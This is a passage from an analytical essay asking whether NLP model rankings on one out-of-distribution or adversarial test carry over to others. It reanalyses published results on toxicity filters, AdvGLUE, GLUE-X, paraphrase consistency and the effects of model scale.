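Two of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested without fine-tuning behave almost exactly like filters that give every comment the same label.

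| Test set | Always "toxic" | T0-3B, instruction only | Always "benign" | LLaMA-7B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 8.0 | 10.60 | 92.0 | 89.70 |
| AdvCivil | 81.6 | 80.92 | 18.4 | 20.17 |
| Implicit Hate | 38.1 | 38.48 | 61.9 | 63.62 |
| ToxiGen | 42.4 | 44.15 | 57.6 | 59.68 |

T0-3B is within 2.6 points of the "toxic" column on all four sets, and LLaMA-7B is within 2.3 points of the "benign" column. On AdvCivil, T0-3B scores at least 17 points higher than every fine-tuned T5 in the previous table, but it would be useless as a filter.

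A model that ignored the text and gradually moved from always answering "toxic" to always answering "benign" would rise in accuracy from 8 to 92 on Civil Comments and fall from 82 to 18 on AdvCivil. It would rise from 38 to 62 on Implicit Hate and from 42 to 58 on ToxiGen. Plotted against Civil Comments accuracy, the Implicit Hate and ToxiGen lines start above the diagonal, have slopes of about 0.28 and 0.18, and end below it. Yuan and colleagues describe much the same pattern in their plots for these two sets, where models do better OOD than on Civil Comments at first and worse later. Label counts alone could therefore produce the direction of all three toxicity lines, including the two that look orderly.

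The fine-tuned models' predictions clearly depend on the text. A filter that ignored the text and scored 87.15% on Civil Comments would score about 22% on AdvCivil, while the T5 baseline scores 57.47%. Even so, differences in how readily the fine-tuned models flag comments could explain the differences between their scores. If one model flagged 5 percentage points fewer of the benign comments than another, and 17 points fewer of the toxic ones, on both test sets, it would score 3.2 points higher on Civil Comments and 12.9 points lower on AdvCivil. That is close to the gap between the top and bottom rows of the T5 table. I chose the 5 and the 17 to fit that gap, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

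Other evidence suggests that the attack matters too. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each comment four times, and averaged a fine-tuned BERT's predictions over the original and the paraphrases. BERT then scored about 63 on AdvCivil. Without paraphrasing, its average over the three OOD sets was 53.88. If it did at least as well on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen as a classifier that always answers "benign", its AdvCivil score was at most 42, and paraphrasing added at least 20 points. Accuracy on Civil Comments also rose, from 88.46 to 90.58. Flagging more comments as toxic would normally raise the AdvCivil score but lower accuracy on Civil Comments, so the paraphrases more likely helped by undoing some of the typos and distractions.

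The two explanations can both be partly right. The attack probably lowers the scores of fine-tuned models in general, while the label counts help determine which model's score drops most. The reversal doesn't occur with paraphrased inputs, where T5-large beats BERT on both Civil Comments (91.32 to 90.58) and AdvCivil (about 71 to 63).

Balanced accuracy, (s + b)/2, would separate the explanations better because it gives every text-blind filter 50% on every test set. If AdvCivil scores still fell as Civil Comments scores rose on this measure, the shortcut explanation would look much stronger. Resampling the test sets to the same class ratio also works. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) resampled its hate-speech datasets to 30% hate and 70% non-hate, because differences in this ratio affect how well classifiers appear to generalise.

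### The worst group in Civil Comments

Teney and colleagues found a milder conflict within Civil Comments. They grouped the comments by label and by the identity mentioned, such as toxic comments that mention Christians or benign ones that mention LGBT people. In the training data, some identities appear with the "toxic" label more often than others, so a model can learn to treat the mention of an identity as evidence of toxicity. Their OOD score is the model's accuracy on its worst group.

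They either fine-tuned all of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, or froze it and trained only a new output layer on top (linear probing). For each approach, they tried five training methods with ten seeds and scored the model after every epoch (one pass through the training data).

With linear probing, the model with the best ID accuracy was very similar to the one with the best worst-group accuracy, while with fine-tuning the two differed more. Both scores usually peaked and then declined, but they peaked at different epochs, so stopping at the ID peak meant giving up some worst-group accuracy. This fits what Andreassen and colleagues found in image models, which lose some robustness late in fine-tuning.

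Label counts could also contribute. When most comments are benign, a model that flags fewer comments raises its overall accuracy but misses more toxic ones, so its accuracy may become lowest on one of the toxic groups. Two of the five training methods, class balancing and a correction for label shift, directly affect this trade-off. The experiment is therefore a good reason to check groups separately when choosing a checkpoint, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning made BERT-tiny rely more on identity words.

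### Hate-speech classifiers on each other's data

Researchers have tested hate-speech classifiers across datasets since at least 2018, and the losses vary widely. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reviews this work. In one experiment it covers, BERT models trained and tested across four datasets lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-averaged F1. Older models sometimes lost more than 30 points. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are hateful with the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags. Macro-averaging gives each label equal weight, so a classifier that always chooses the more common label scores low.

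In the largest experiment, Fortuna and colleagues (2021) trained 1,698 classifiers with different algorithms and datasets. According to the summary in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023), generalisation depended on the model as well as the dataset, and a classifier had to do well on its own dataset before it could do well on another. A buyer therefore has reason to drop a candidate with a poor ID score, but not to prefer one with a good score, because many classifiers that do well on their own dataset may still do poorly on another.

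These studies mostly measure how much performance falls, and even a 30-point fall doesn't show whether the ranking of models changed. They do show that performance depends heavily on what each dataset's creators meant by hate. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) trained BERT on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and found it poorly suited to detecting sexist or racist tweets. None of the coherent topics in the Wikipedia data had a strong link to sexism or racism, so the model had seen little of the kind of abuse it was tested on.

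Definitions also keep changing. *LLMs and Finetuning* (2023) notes that some researchers reduce several categories to "hate" and "not hate", while others have redefined "extreme speech" in consultation with the communities it targets.

### How a definition can reorder models

Three sets of tweets give a rough idea of how the definition of toxicity affects scores. The T5-large that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on Civil Comments scores 85.00 on OLID, which labels offensive tweets, and 75.98 on HSOL, where they count both hateful and merely offensive tweets as toxic. On Implicit Hate, where only hate counts, it scores 63.77, barely above the 61.9 for always answering "benign". The definition explains only some of the gap, because implied hate is also harder to spot and the label counts differ. But a change in definition could change a ranking on its own.

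Take 1,000 invented comments: 100 hateful, 100 insulting but not hateful, and 800 harmless. Two filters flag the following numbers.

| | Hateful | Insulting | Harmless | Accuracy if insults are toxic | Accuracy if only hate is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 90 | 90 | 40 | 94% | 86% |
| Filter B | 90 | 50 | 20 | 92% | 92% |

Filter A leads by two points under the first definition and trails by six under the second. The comments and the filters' decisions are the same in both columns, so robustness can't explain the change. If the two definitions belonged to two datasets, the ranking would appear not to transfer.

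A threshold-free score such as the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a filter rates a random toxic comment above a random benign one) would remove the effects of label counts and of how readily each filter flags comments, but not the effect of the toxicity definition, which decides which comments count as toxic. Scoring insults, the disputed category, separately does help. Without them, A gets 850 of 900 comments right and B gets 870, so B is slightly better on the comments that both definitions label the same way. The choice between the filters then depends on whether the buyer's own rules forbid insults.

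## From new domains to adversarial and paraphrased text

A forum owner who has ranked toxicity filters on tweets doesn't know how they would rank on insults with deliberate typos, or on abuse reworded to sound polite. The two OOD tests that have disagreed most so far are SciTail, a new source of text, and PAWS, where small changes of wording alter the meaning. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, the OPT models lead on SciTail and come last on PAWS. The ranking of T5 toxicity filters on AdvCivil, the attacked version of Civil Comments, was also almost independent of their ranking on tweets.

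### Why the order might hold, and why it might not

A model that has learned the task better should do better on every kind of text. If it has learned that "the nurse called the doctor" doesn't mean the doctor called the nurse, that helps with contracts, swapped names and paraphrases.

Shortcuts are the reason for doubt. An adversarial set often consists of examples on which a particular shortcut fails, while a new domain may leave the same shortcut working most of the time. Suppose a model properly works out a share k of the examples and guesses on the rest, and its guesses are right with probability g. Then

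score = k + (1 − k)g

Two hypothetical NLI models each choose between two labels. Model A can work out the correct label for 60% of examples and guesses the rest from word overlap. Model B can work out 70% and guesses the rest at random. Among the examples Model A can't work out, word overlap gives the right label for 80% of those from contracts and none of the adversarial ones.

| Model | k | Contracts | Adversarial set |
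|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 92 | 60 |
| B | 0.7 | 85 | 85 |

B has the higher k, but it loses by 7 points on contracts and wins by 25 on the adversarial set. If both models guessed the same way, their g would be equal, and B would lead on every test where guessing can fail. Rankings should therefore hold up best among models that differ greatly in k, and worst among models with similar k that guess differently.

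Kumar and Mishra make both arguments in general terms. A model that relies on misleading cues is vulnerable both to new domains and to attackers who exploit those cues, so fixing one weakness can fix the other. They also warn that training a model to be rigidly consistent could make it less able to adapt to new inputs. We can't tell from either argument how large the effects are, so we need scores for the same models on both kinds of test.

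### Adversarial GLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, the best-known multi-task adversarial benchmark. It has adversarial versions of five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests: sentiment (SST-2), two NLI sets (MNLI and RTE), detecting duplicate questions on Quora (QQP), and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Models train on the ordinary GLUE data, so a buyer can compare their ordinary and adversarial scores.

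Most of the 4,978 test examples come from programs that alter a text until a model gets it wrong. Some programs swap in synonyms or typos ("fo01ish"), and others rearrange the syntax or add distractions such as random web links. The programs attacked a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a RoBERTa ensemble, and Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fooled all three. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in if at least four chose the original label. Automatic and human checks together removed around 90% of the successful attacks. The benchmark also includes human-crafted examples from four earlier sources, including ANLI.

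The table gives average scores for the six pretrained models, all large versions, and their scores on five of the eleven attack types.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Typos | Rearranged syntax | Distractions | CheckList | StressTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 74.87 | 57.41 | 47.22 | 45.08 | 52.06 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 67.61 | 63.76 | 49.14 | 45.55 | 39.69 |
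| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 67.94 | 50.54 | 42.20 | 69.02 | 23.20 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 57.19 | 50.49 | 41.89 | 37.78 | 28.35 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 45.12 | 43.47 | 33.30 | 32.20 | 26.29 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 31.96 | 44.86 | 24.16 | 16.33 | 23.20 |

Kendall's tau between the GLUE and AdvGLUE rankings is 0.33. Most of the disagreement comes from ELECTRA, which ranks first on GLUE and fifth on AdvGLUE. Tau is 0.8 when ELECTRA is excluded.

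ELECTRA's fall comes almost entirely from the two NLI sets. It ranks between second and fourth on sentiment, QNLI and QQP, but scores 14.62 on the matched part of MNLI, which has three labels, and 23.03 on RTE, which has two. Reversing all its RTE answers would raise that score to about 77, close to DeBERTa's 78.95. So either these examples mislead ELECTRA very consistently, or something went wrong with the labels in its evaluation. We can't tell which from the published scores, so ELECTRA's average isn't enough reason for a buyer to rule it out.

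The six models rank in nearly the same order under all seven types of automatic attack, with a mean tau of 0.86. The rankings under typos and rearranged syntax, which look like very different problems, still have a tau of 0.6. But all these examples had to fool the same three models, and that shared filter probably makes the rankings more alike than the attacks alone would. The filter also puts BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage, although Wang and colleagues tested versions with new random seeds.

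Model rankings agree much less across the four human-crafted types. The mean tau is 0.34 among these types and 0.53 between them and the automatic attacks. T5 leads by 23 points on CheckList, which here tests negation and the order of events, but ties for last on StressTest, which here tests reasoning about numbers. Some of the disagreement is noise, since one type has only 57 examples, and some comes from the tasks, since StressTest covers only MNLI and CheckList doesn't cover it. Still, T5's swing is too large to be sampling error, so two adversarial sets can test quite different skills.

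### The same models on new domains

AdvGLUE and GLUE-X have four models and five tasks in common. For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same GLUE training data but tested them on text from other sources. The overlap allows a rough comparison of domain shift with adversarial examples for each task.

| Task | Order on other sources | Order on AdvGLUE | Pairs in the same order |
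|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | ELECTRA, T5, RoBERTa, BERT | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | 5 of 6 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa, ELECTRA, T5, BERT | RoBERTa, T5, BERT, ELECTRA | 4 of 6 |
| QNLI | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | 6 of 6 |
| RTE | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | T5, RoBERTa, BERT, ELECTRA | 4 of 6 |
| QQP | ELECTRA, RoBERTa, T5, BERT | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | 4 of 6 |

Across the five tasks, 23 of the 30 pairs keep their order, for a tau of 0.53. As usual, including the weak model, BERT, raises the agreement. Pairs that include BERT agree in 13 of 15 cases, while pairs among ELECTRA, T5 and RoBERTa agree in 10 of 15, for a tau of 0.33. That is above the average expected by chance, but 15 comparisons among three models are far too few to rule chance out.

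The two teams also fine-tuned the models separately, so the seeds and settings differ as well as the tests, which probably lowers the agreement. The GLUE-X tests for RTE include HANS, which is itself adversarial. Taken at face value, the results show that a domain test works well for ruling out BERT but helps only slightly in choosing among the other three models.

### Changing the training data

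Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, approached the question from the other side. They kept the pretrained model fixed, changed the training data or method, and measured both OOD accuracy and adversarial robustness. Their five versions were:

- plain training on one dataset
- training on extra datasets
- augmentation, which adds automatically edited copies of the examples
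- debiasing, which discourages the model from using known shortcuts
- filtering, which throws away the 90% of examples that are easiest to get right by shortcut

The NLI comparison uses RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SNLI. The OOD average covers ten scores, three of them from HANS, and the adversarial test alters SNLI test examples in six ways, such as swapping characters or replacing words. The model trained on filtered data has the best OOD average (65.75, against 61.74 for plain training) but is by far the worst on the altered examples. Kendall's tau between the OOD and adversarial averages is 0.2. Without the filtered model it is 1, meaning the remaining models rank in the same order on both. This looks like a clear case of filtering improving robustness to one shift while reducing robustness to another.

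Splitting the OOD average changes the picture.

| Training | SNLI (ID) | HANS (3 scores) | Other OOD (7 scores) | Altered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.6 | 46.1 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| Extra dataset | 87.8 | 50.8 | 68.7 | 80.0 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 | 50.7 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 51.2 | 68.6 | 80.1 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 64.3 |

The filtered model's whole advantage comes from HANS. On the other seven scores, the five versions are within 0.3 points of each other. Those seven scores come from diagnostic and stress tests rather than new sources of text, so the NLI experiment provides little evidence about domain shift. It mostly compares performance on HANS, which tests for shortcuts, with performance on altered SNLI.

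The altered examples are still SNLI examples, so the filtered model, which gets only 62.6% of the originals right, was unlikely to do well on them. It scores slightly higher on the altered text than on the original. Its low adversarial score therefore reflects what it failed to learn about SNLI from a tenth of the data, and isn't evidence that altering its inputs fools it unusually easily. Gokhale and colleagues also counted how many attempts an attack program needed to fool each model, and the filtered model was only a little worse than the one with plain training, at 51 attempts against 54. The perfect tau among the other four versions also means little, because their adversarial scores span less than half a point.

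The question-answering experiment is a better test because its six OOD sets come from different sources than the ID set, including school exams and medical articles. The model was BERT, the ID set was NaturalQuestions, and the scores are exact match.

| Training | NaturalQuestions (ID) | Six new domains | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.76 | 32.91 | 59.54 |
| Extra datasets | 65.07 | 42.69 | 60.98 |
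| Augmentation | 63.84 | 32.35 | 60.50 |
| Debiasing | 64.58 | 34.34 | 60.58 |
| Filtering | 49.56 | 21.38 | 47.38 |

Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order on new domains and altered questions, so tau is 0.8. The tenth pair switches order because augmentation helps slightly on altered questions and hurts slightly on new domains. That makes sense, since its edits to the training questions resemble the edits in the adversarial test, and one of the six alterations uses the same editing method.

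The sizes of the gains differ much more than the order does. Extra datasets add 9.8 points on new domains but only 1.4 on altered questions, so a buyer who saw only the second figure would badly underrate the extra datasets. The ID ranking matches the adversarial ranking exactly, so in this pool a buyer could have got the same order from ID accuracy alone.

### Prompted models under attack

There is less evidence on prompted models. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral 8x7B on two adversarial benchmarks and two sets that they treat as OOD, 300 product reviews and 100 medical cases. They ran each model as it was and with two methods that clean up or rewrite the input first. Within each model, the correlation between adversarial and OOD scores was about zero for LLaMA2-7B,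 negative for LLaMA2-13B and positive for Mixtral.

The researchers suggest that size and architecture matter, but with only three set-ups per model, a single method that works badly can determine whether a correlation is positive or negative. On sentiment with attacked prompts, the clean-up method cut LLaMA2-13B's accuracy from 77.4% to 58.3% and raised Mixtral's from 80.2% to 85.5%. Each correlation also describes how one model's scores change with its inputs, so it doesn't show whether the three models keep their order.

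### Consistency is not accuracy

On paraphrase tests, ranking models by consistency (giving the same answer to reworded inputs) can conflict with ranking them by accuracy on datasets like PAWS. A classifier that ignores word order gives the same answer when a sentence's words are reordered, so it can't distinguish "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York".

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, measured consistency across paraphrases for two unusual kinds of NLI. In one, the model chooses the likelier explanation of a short story. In the other, it decides whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. For instance, "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" weakens the conclusion that a woman is getting a strike. Crowdworkers wrote 7,782 valid paraphrases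 of 1,000 such problems.

If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that a model gets right, the chance that two random paraphrases are both right or both wrong is

P_C = 1 − 2 × E[θ(1 − θ)]

where E is the average over problems. A model with 80% accuracy could have a P_C of 1, if it gets every wording of 80% of the problems right and every wording of the rest wrong. It could also have a P_C as low as 0.68, if it gets 80% of the wordings of every problem right. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore differ a lot, and the errors of the second come from wording alone.

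On the story task, the two simplest models are the most consistent. After a correction for how Srikanth and colleagues sampled the problems, the scores are:

| Model | Accuracy on paraphrases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.4 | 100 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3 Curie, prompted | 51.4 | 79.1 |

Tau between the two columns is 0.1. Someone who ranked the models by consistency alone would choose one that performs barely better than chance.

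The order of the top two models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, depends on whether the scores are corrected for how the problems were sampled. Without the correction, DeBERTa leads on both accuracy (73.5 against 56.4) and consistency (78.4 against 69.8). The researchers picked problems evenly across RoBERTa's levels of confidence, which put far more of RoBERTa's mistakes into the sample than a random draw would. The correction, which is meant to undo this, brings RoBERTa within 2 points of its accuracy on the full original test but leaves DeBERTa 13 points short of its own, so it may not suit DeBERTa equally well. On the full original test, DeBERTa leads by 7 points. These data don't settle which model handles rewording better.

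A paraphrase set can be adversarial in the same way. To build *RoParQ* (2025), researchers reworded multiple-choice questions and kept those that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. The benchmark sensibly reports accuracy and consistency separately, but it will probably be harder for Llama models and their relatives than for other models.

### Does the order survive rewording?

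Rankings of prompted models mostly carry over to paraphrased text, at least when the models span a wide range of ability. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tests 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using five rewordings of each question written by GPT-4o mini. Most models lose accuracy on the reworded questions. On MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 score lower. But the rank correlation (tau) between the original and reworded rankings is above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

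That figure would be lower for any realistic shortlist, because the models' average accuracies run from 24% to 87% and models closer in accuracy are harder to rank consistently. Thirty-four models make 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 pairs change order, and all of them could be close competitors. The two rankings also use the same questions, so a model that happens to know the answers has an advantage in both. Two tests with different questions would agree less, even if wording made no difference.

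Srikanth and colleagues found that RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones in three of their four datasets. The human-written paraphrases changed more of the words and sentence structure. Rankings that hold when GPT-4o mini rewords the text may hold less well when real users reword it.

The 34 models show the same odd relation between consistency and accuracy. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, more consistent models are less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the correlation is +0.79. The researchers find the negative correlation hard to explain, but it may come from models that score at chance. In their accuracy table, six of the smaller models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as they would if each always chose the same option number. Such a model would be perfectly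 consistent without being accurate, so consistency scores are best interpreted after removing models at chance.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, also found that two prompted 7-billion-parameter models were less accurate on science questions when the questions were reworded. This is evidence that rewording lowers scores, but with only one pair of models to compare, it is almost no evidence about rankings.

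### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repetition with close variants. Its 544 prompts are easy for people and form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout; they test the same skill, though the right answer may change. All 18 models are prompted, not fine-tuned, and the exam is only partly a test of text because 58% of the prompts include an image.

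Each model answers every prompt six times. The ordinary score is the share of answers that are right. The strict score is the chance that sixteen answers, four for each prompt in a family, are all right. The five best models get ordinary scores of 96% to 98%, but their strict scores average 86%.

The two measures rank the models in almost the same order. Of the 153 pairs of models, 150 are in the same order on both, two are reversed and one is tied on the ordinary score, so tau is 0.97. Part of this agreement is automatic because both scores come from the same answers, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence that rankings carry over to new kinds of text.

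The strict score spreads the leading models further apart. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on single answers and by 11.9 on the strict measure. The margins of error also grow, from under 2 points to between 4 and 6, but the gap grows faster. The strict gap is also the one that matters to a buyer whose system must handle the same request correctly over and over.

If errors were random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does so 92.4% of the time because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. But those prompts mostly belong to different families. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures have them on only one of their four prompts. Passing three variants is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the fourth.

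Like AdvGLUE, this exam has a selection effect. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a panel of earlier Gemini, Claude and GPT models had failed on it. None of the panel models are among the 18, but many of the 18 are successors to them. If a family's newer models share the weaknesses of its older ones, they would rank lower here than on easy prompts chosen without a panel.

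## How pretraining scale and data change the pattern

A bigger model, or one pretrained on more text, could help in three ways. It could raise scores on unfamiliar text, raise them by more than the gain in ID accuracy predicts (an increase in effective robustness), or bring the rankings on different OOD tests closer together. Only the third would make a single OOD test a safer guide, and there is less evidence on it than on the other two.

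A toy formula separates these effects. Suppose a model's score on OOD test j is

score_j = a_j + b_j × (ID score) + c_j × z + scatter

Here z counts how many times the parameter count has doubled from the smallest candidate, b_j is the slope of the ID trend, and c_j is what each doubling adds at a fixed ID score. A bigger model has more effective robustness on test j if c_j is positive. For the rankings, what matters is how c compares between tests. Among models with equal ID scores, size adds this amount to the covariance between tests 1 and 2:

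c₁ × c₂ × Var(z)

Size makes the two rankings more alike if both values of c are positive and less alike if one is negative, even when bigger models do better on average. Suppose both slopes are 1, and one model has four times the parameters of another and scores one point higher on familiar text. If c is +1 on paraphrases and −1 on contracts, the bigger model scores three points higher on paraphrases and one point lower on contracts.

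### BERT and RoBERTa in 2020

The early evidence came from BERT and related models. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained 13 models, ranging from a bag-of-words classifier to RoBERTa-large, on one source and tested them on another, such as reviews of American restaurants and then of Japanese ones. The pretrained models usually lost less performance than the older ones, but a larger BERT or ALBERT did not lose less than a smaller one. RoBERTa-large was more robust than BERT-large, and the researchers suggest its larger pretraining corpus as a likely reason.

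The contrast is sharper in their appendix, which has scores for BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on 22 pairings of a training source with an OOD source. BERT-large beats BERT-base in 15 of the 22, while RoBERTa-large beats BERT-large in all 22. Twelve of the pairings are restaurant reviews, on which these models are often within a point of each other. Without those, the counts are 8 of 10 and 10 of 10.

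RoBERTa's developers also trained it for longer and with bigger batches, so the extra text may not explain all of the improvement. The amount of text alone also can't explain robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the GloVe word vectors in some of their older models were trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 3 billion for BERT.

The measure here is the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, and a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. After training on SST, BERT-large beats BERT-base by 1.7 points on SST and by 0.8 on IMDb, so it has the wider gap even though it scores higher on both datasets.

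Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested models on examples where shortcuts fail. They fine-tuned each model with five seeds, on MNLI to test it on HANS and on Quora question pairs (QQP) to test it on the Quora part of PAWS.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
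| BERT-base, no pretraining | None | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Larger models and more pretraining text both improve scores on HANS. Going from base to large adds 8.9 points for BERT but only 3.0 for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, so the gain from size was smaller with more text. On PAWS neither helps much, and a model with no pretraining scores slightly higher than BERT-large. Kendall's tau between the HANS and PAWS rankings of the four pretrained models is 0.33. The two pairs that switch order both include RoBERTa-large, whose PAWS scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 across seeds, so the difference in rankings may be noise.

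Tu and colleagues trace the uneven gains to the fine-tuning data. MNLI contains 727 examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. When the researchers removed the non-entailed examples with the most word overlap, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random didn't cause a comparable drop. Pretraining apparently helped mainly by letting the models learn from a few counterexamples.

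QQP has only 247 comparable counterexamples, and models seem to need more of them to do well on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 examples of each test, every model soon got HANS entirely right but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average against 9.2) and have more complex syntax. In the toy formula, then, c_j depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the test, so the same increase in size can help a lot or hardly at all.

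Fine-tuning time matters about as much as model size here. BERT-base scored 53.8 on HANS in earlier work and 62.5 after the longer fine-tuning in this study. Tripling its parameters produced a similar gain. Accuracy levelled off after about three epochs on MNLI but kept rising until around the tenth on HANS. If every model is fine-tuned for only three epochs, a comparison of sizes may partly measure how quickly each model learns rare cases.

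### T5-large against T5-3B

In a more recent comparison on the BOSS benchmark, Yuan and colleagues fully fine-tuned T5-3B on the same in-distribution data as their smaller T5 baseline.

| Task | Test set | T5-large | T5-3B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (ID) | 90.94 | 90.63 | −0.3 |
| | DynaSent | 47.38 | 51.11 | +3.7 |
| | SemEval | 49.90 | 50.93 | +1.0 |
| | SST | 75.16 | 74.13 | −1.0 |
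| NLI | MNLI (ID) | 89.40 | 90.64 | +1.2 |
| | ANLI | 36.19 | 45.97 | +9.8 |
| | ContractNLI | 37.06 | 44.57 | +7.5 |
| | WANLI | 63.32 | 65.16 | +1.8 |
| Question answering | SQuAD (ID) | 93.14 | 94.38 | +1.2 |
| | AdversarialQA | 51.19 | 57.48 | +6.3 |
| | NewsQA | 63.77 | 66.40 | +2.6 |
| | SearchQA | 37.47 | 34.75 | −2.7 |

The paper is inconsistent about which smaller model it used. In the June 2023 version, the tables for choosing test sets list these scores under T5-large, but the description of the training methods lists T5-base. T5-large seems more likely because several tables list it. If the model was T5-base, the larger model is about thirteen times its size, not four times.

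The toxicity results are even less certain, because the paper reports two sets of baseline scores. T5-3B gains 3.3 points on AdvCivil and loses 0.7 on Implicit Hate against one set, but gains 10.1 on AdvCivil and 0.8 on Implicit Hate against the other. The change has the same sign against both sets only on AdvCivil and ToxiGen, where T5-3B gains.

In all four tasks, the biggest gain is on the adversarial set: DynaSent, ANLI, AdversarialQA and AdvCivil. With three OOD sets per task, this would happen by chance about once in 81 times. One possible reason is that people wrote many of these examples to fool BERT and RoBERTa models far smaller than T5-3B, and the larger model may share fewer of their mistakes. Another is that Yuan and colleagues favoured sets on which the smaller T5 did badly, which makes it easier for any other model to beat.

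The gain on ContractNLI is not worth much, because T5-3B's score of 44.57 is still below the 46.29 that a model would get by giving every contract the same label. The loss on SST is smaller than the sampling error of a single score. The loss on SearchQA, which has nearly 17,000 questions, is too large for sampling error to explain, although a different fine-tuning seed might change it.

Not all of the gains amount to effective robustness, either. The question-answering trends in BOSS get steeper at high SQuAD scores, so a 1.2-point gain on SQuAD might be enough to predict the 6.3-point gain on AdversarialQA. The evidence for effective robustness is stronger on DynaSent, where T5-3B scores 3.7 points higher than T5-large despite scoring slightly lower on Amazon. A rising trend would predict a slightly lower DynaSent score.

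Adding one larger model to a pool can raise or lower the agreement between tests. One pool contains four versions of the smaller T5 trained for question answering, using plain fine-tuning, FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing. Across these four, tau is 0 between AdversarialQA and NewsQA and 0.33 between AdversarialQA and SearchQA. Adding T5-3B raises the first tau to 0.4 and lowers the second to 0, because T5-3B ranks first on AdversarialQA and NewsQA but fourth of five on SearchQA. The four small models are within 0.6 points of each other on AdversarialQA, so their order means little, but T5-3B's position is much more reliable.

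### Size, prompts and pretraining text, one at a time

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) changed one factor at a time. They fine-tuned each model on different-sized samples of the ID data, plotted OOD score against ID score, and compared the curves at equal ID scores. A model with a higher curve has greater effective robustness. The table gives their results for each task, averaged over its OOD sets.

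| Change | NLI | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT, five sizes | Little change | Clear gain | Little change |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Gain with few examples | Gain with few examples | Not tested |
| More pretraining text for RoBERTa | Gain | Gain | No clear change |

Liu and colleagues compare BERT models of 2 to 24 layers at equal ID accuracy and average HANS with other sets. Their NLI result is compatible with the 8.9 points that BERT gained on HANS in the study by Tu and colleagues, because that study reports raw accuracy, which rose on MNLI as well. A larger BERT can therefore be more accurate at NLI on unfamiliar text without being more robust than expected from its ID accuracy. The flat result for question answering agrees with the weak effect of size that Awadalla and colleagues found within the BERT and GPT-2 families.

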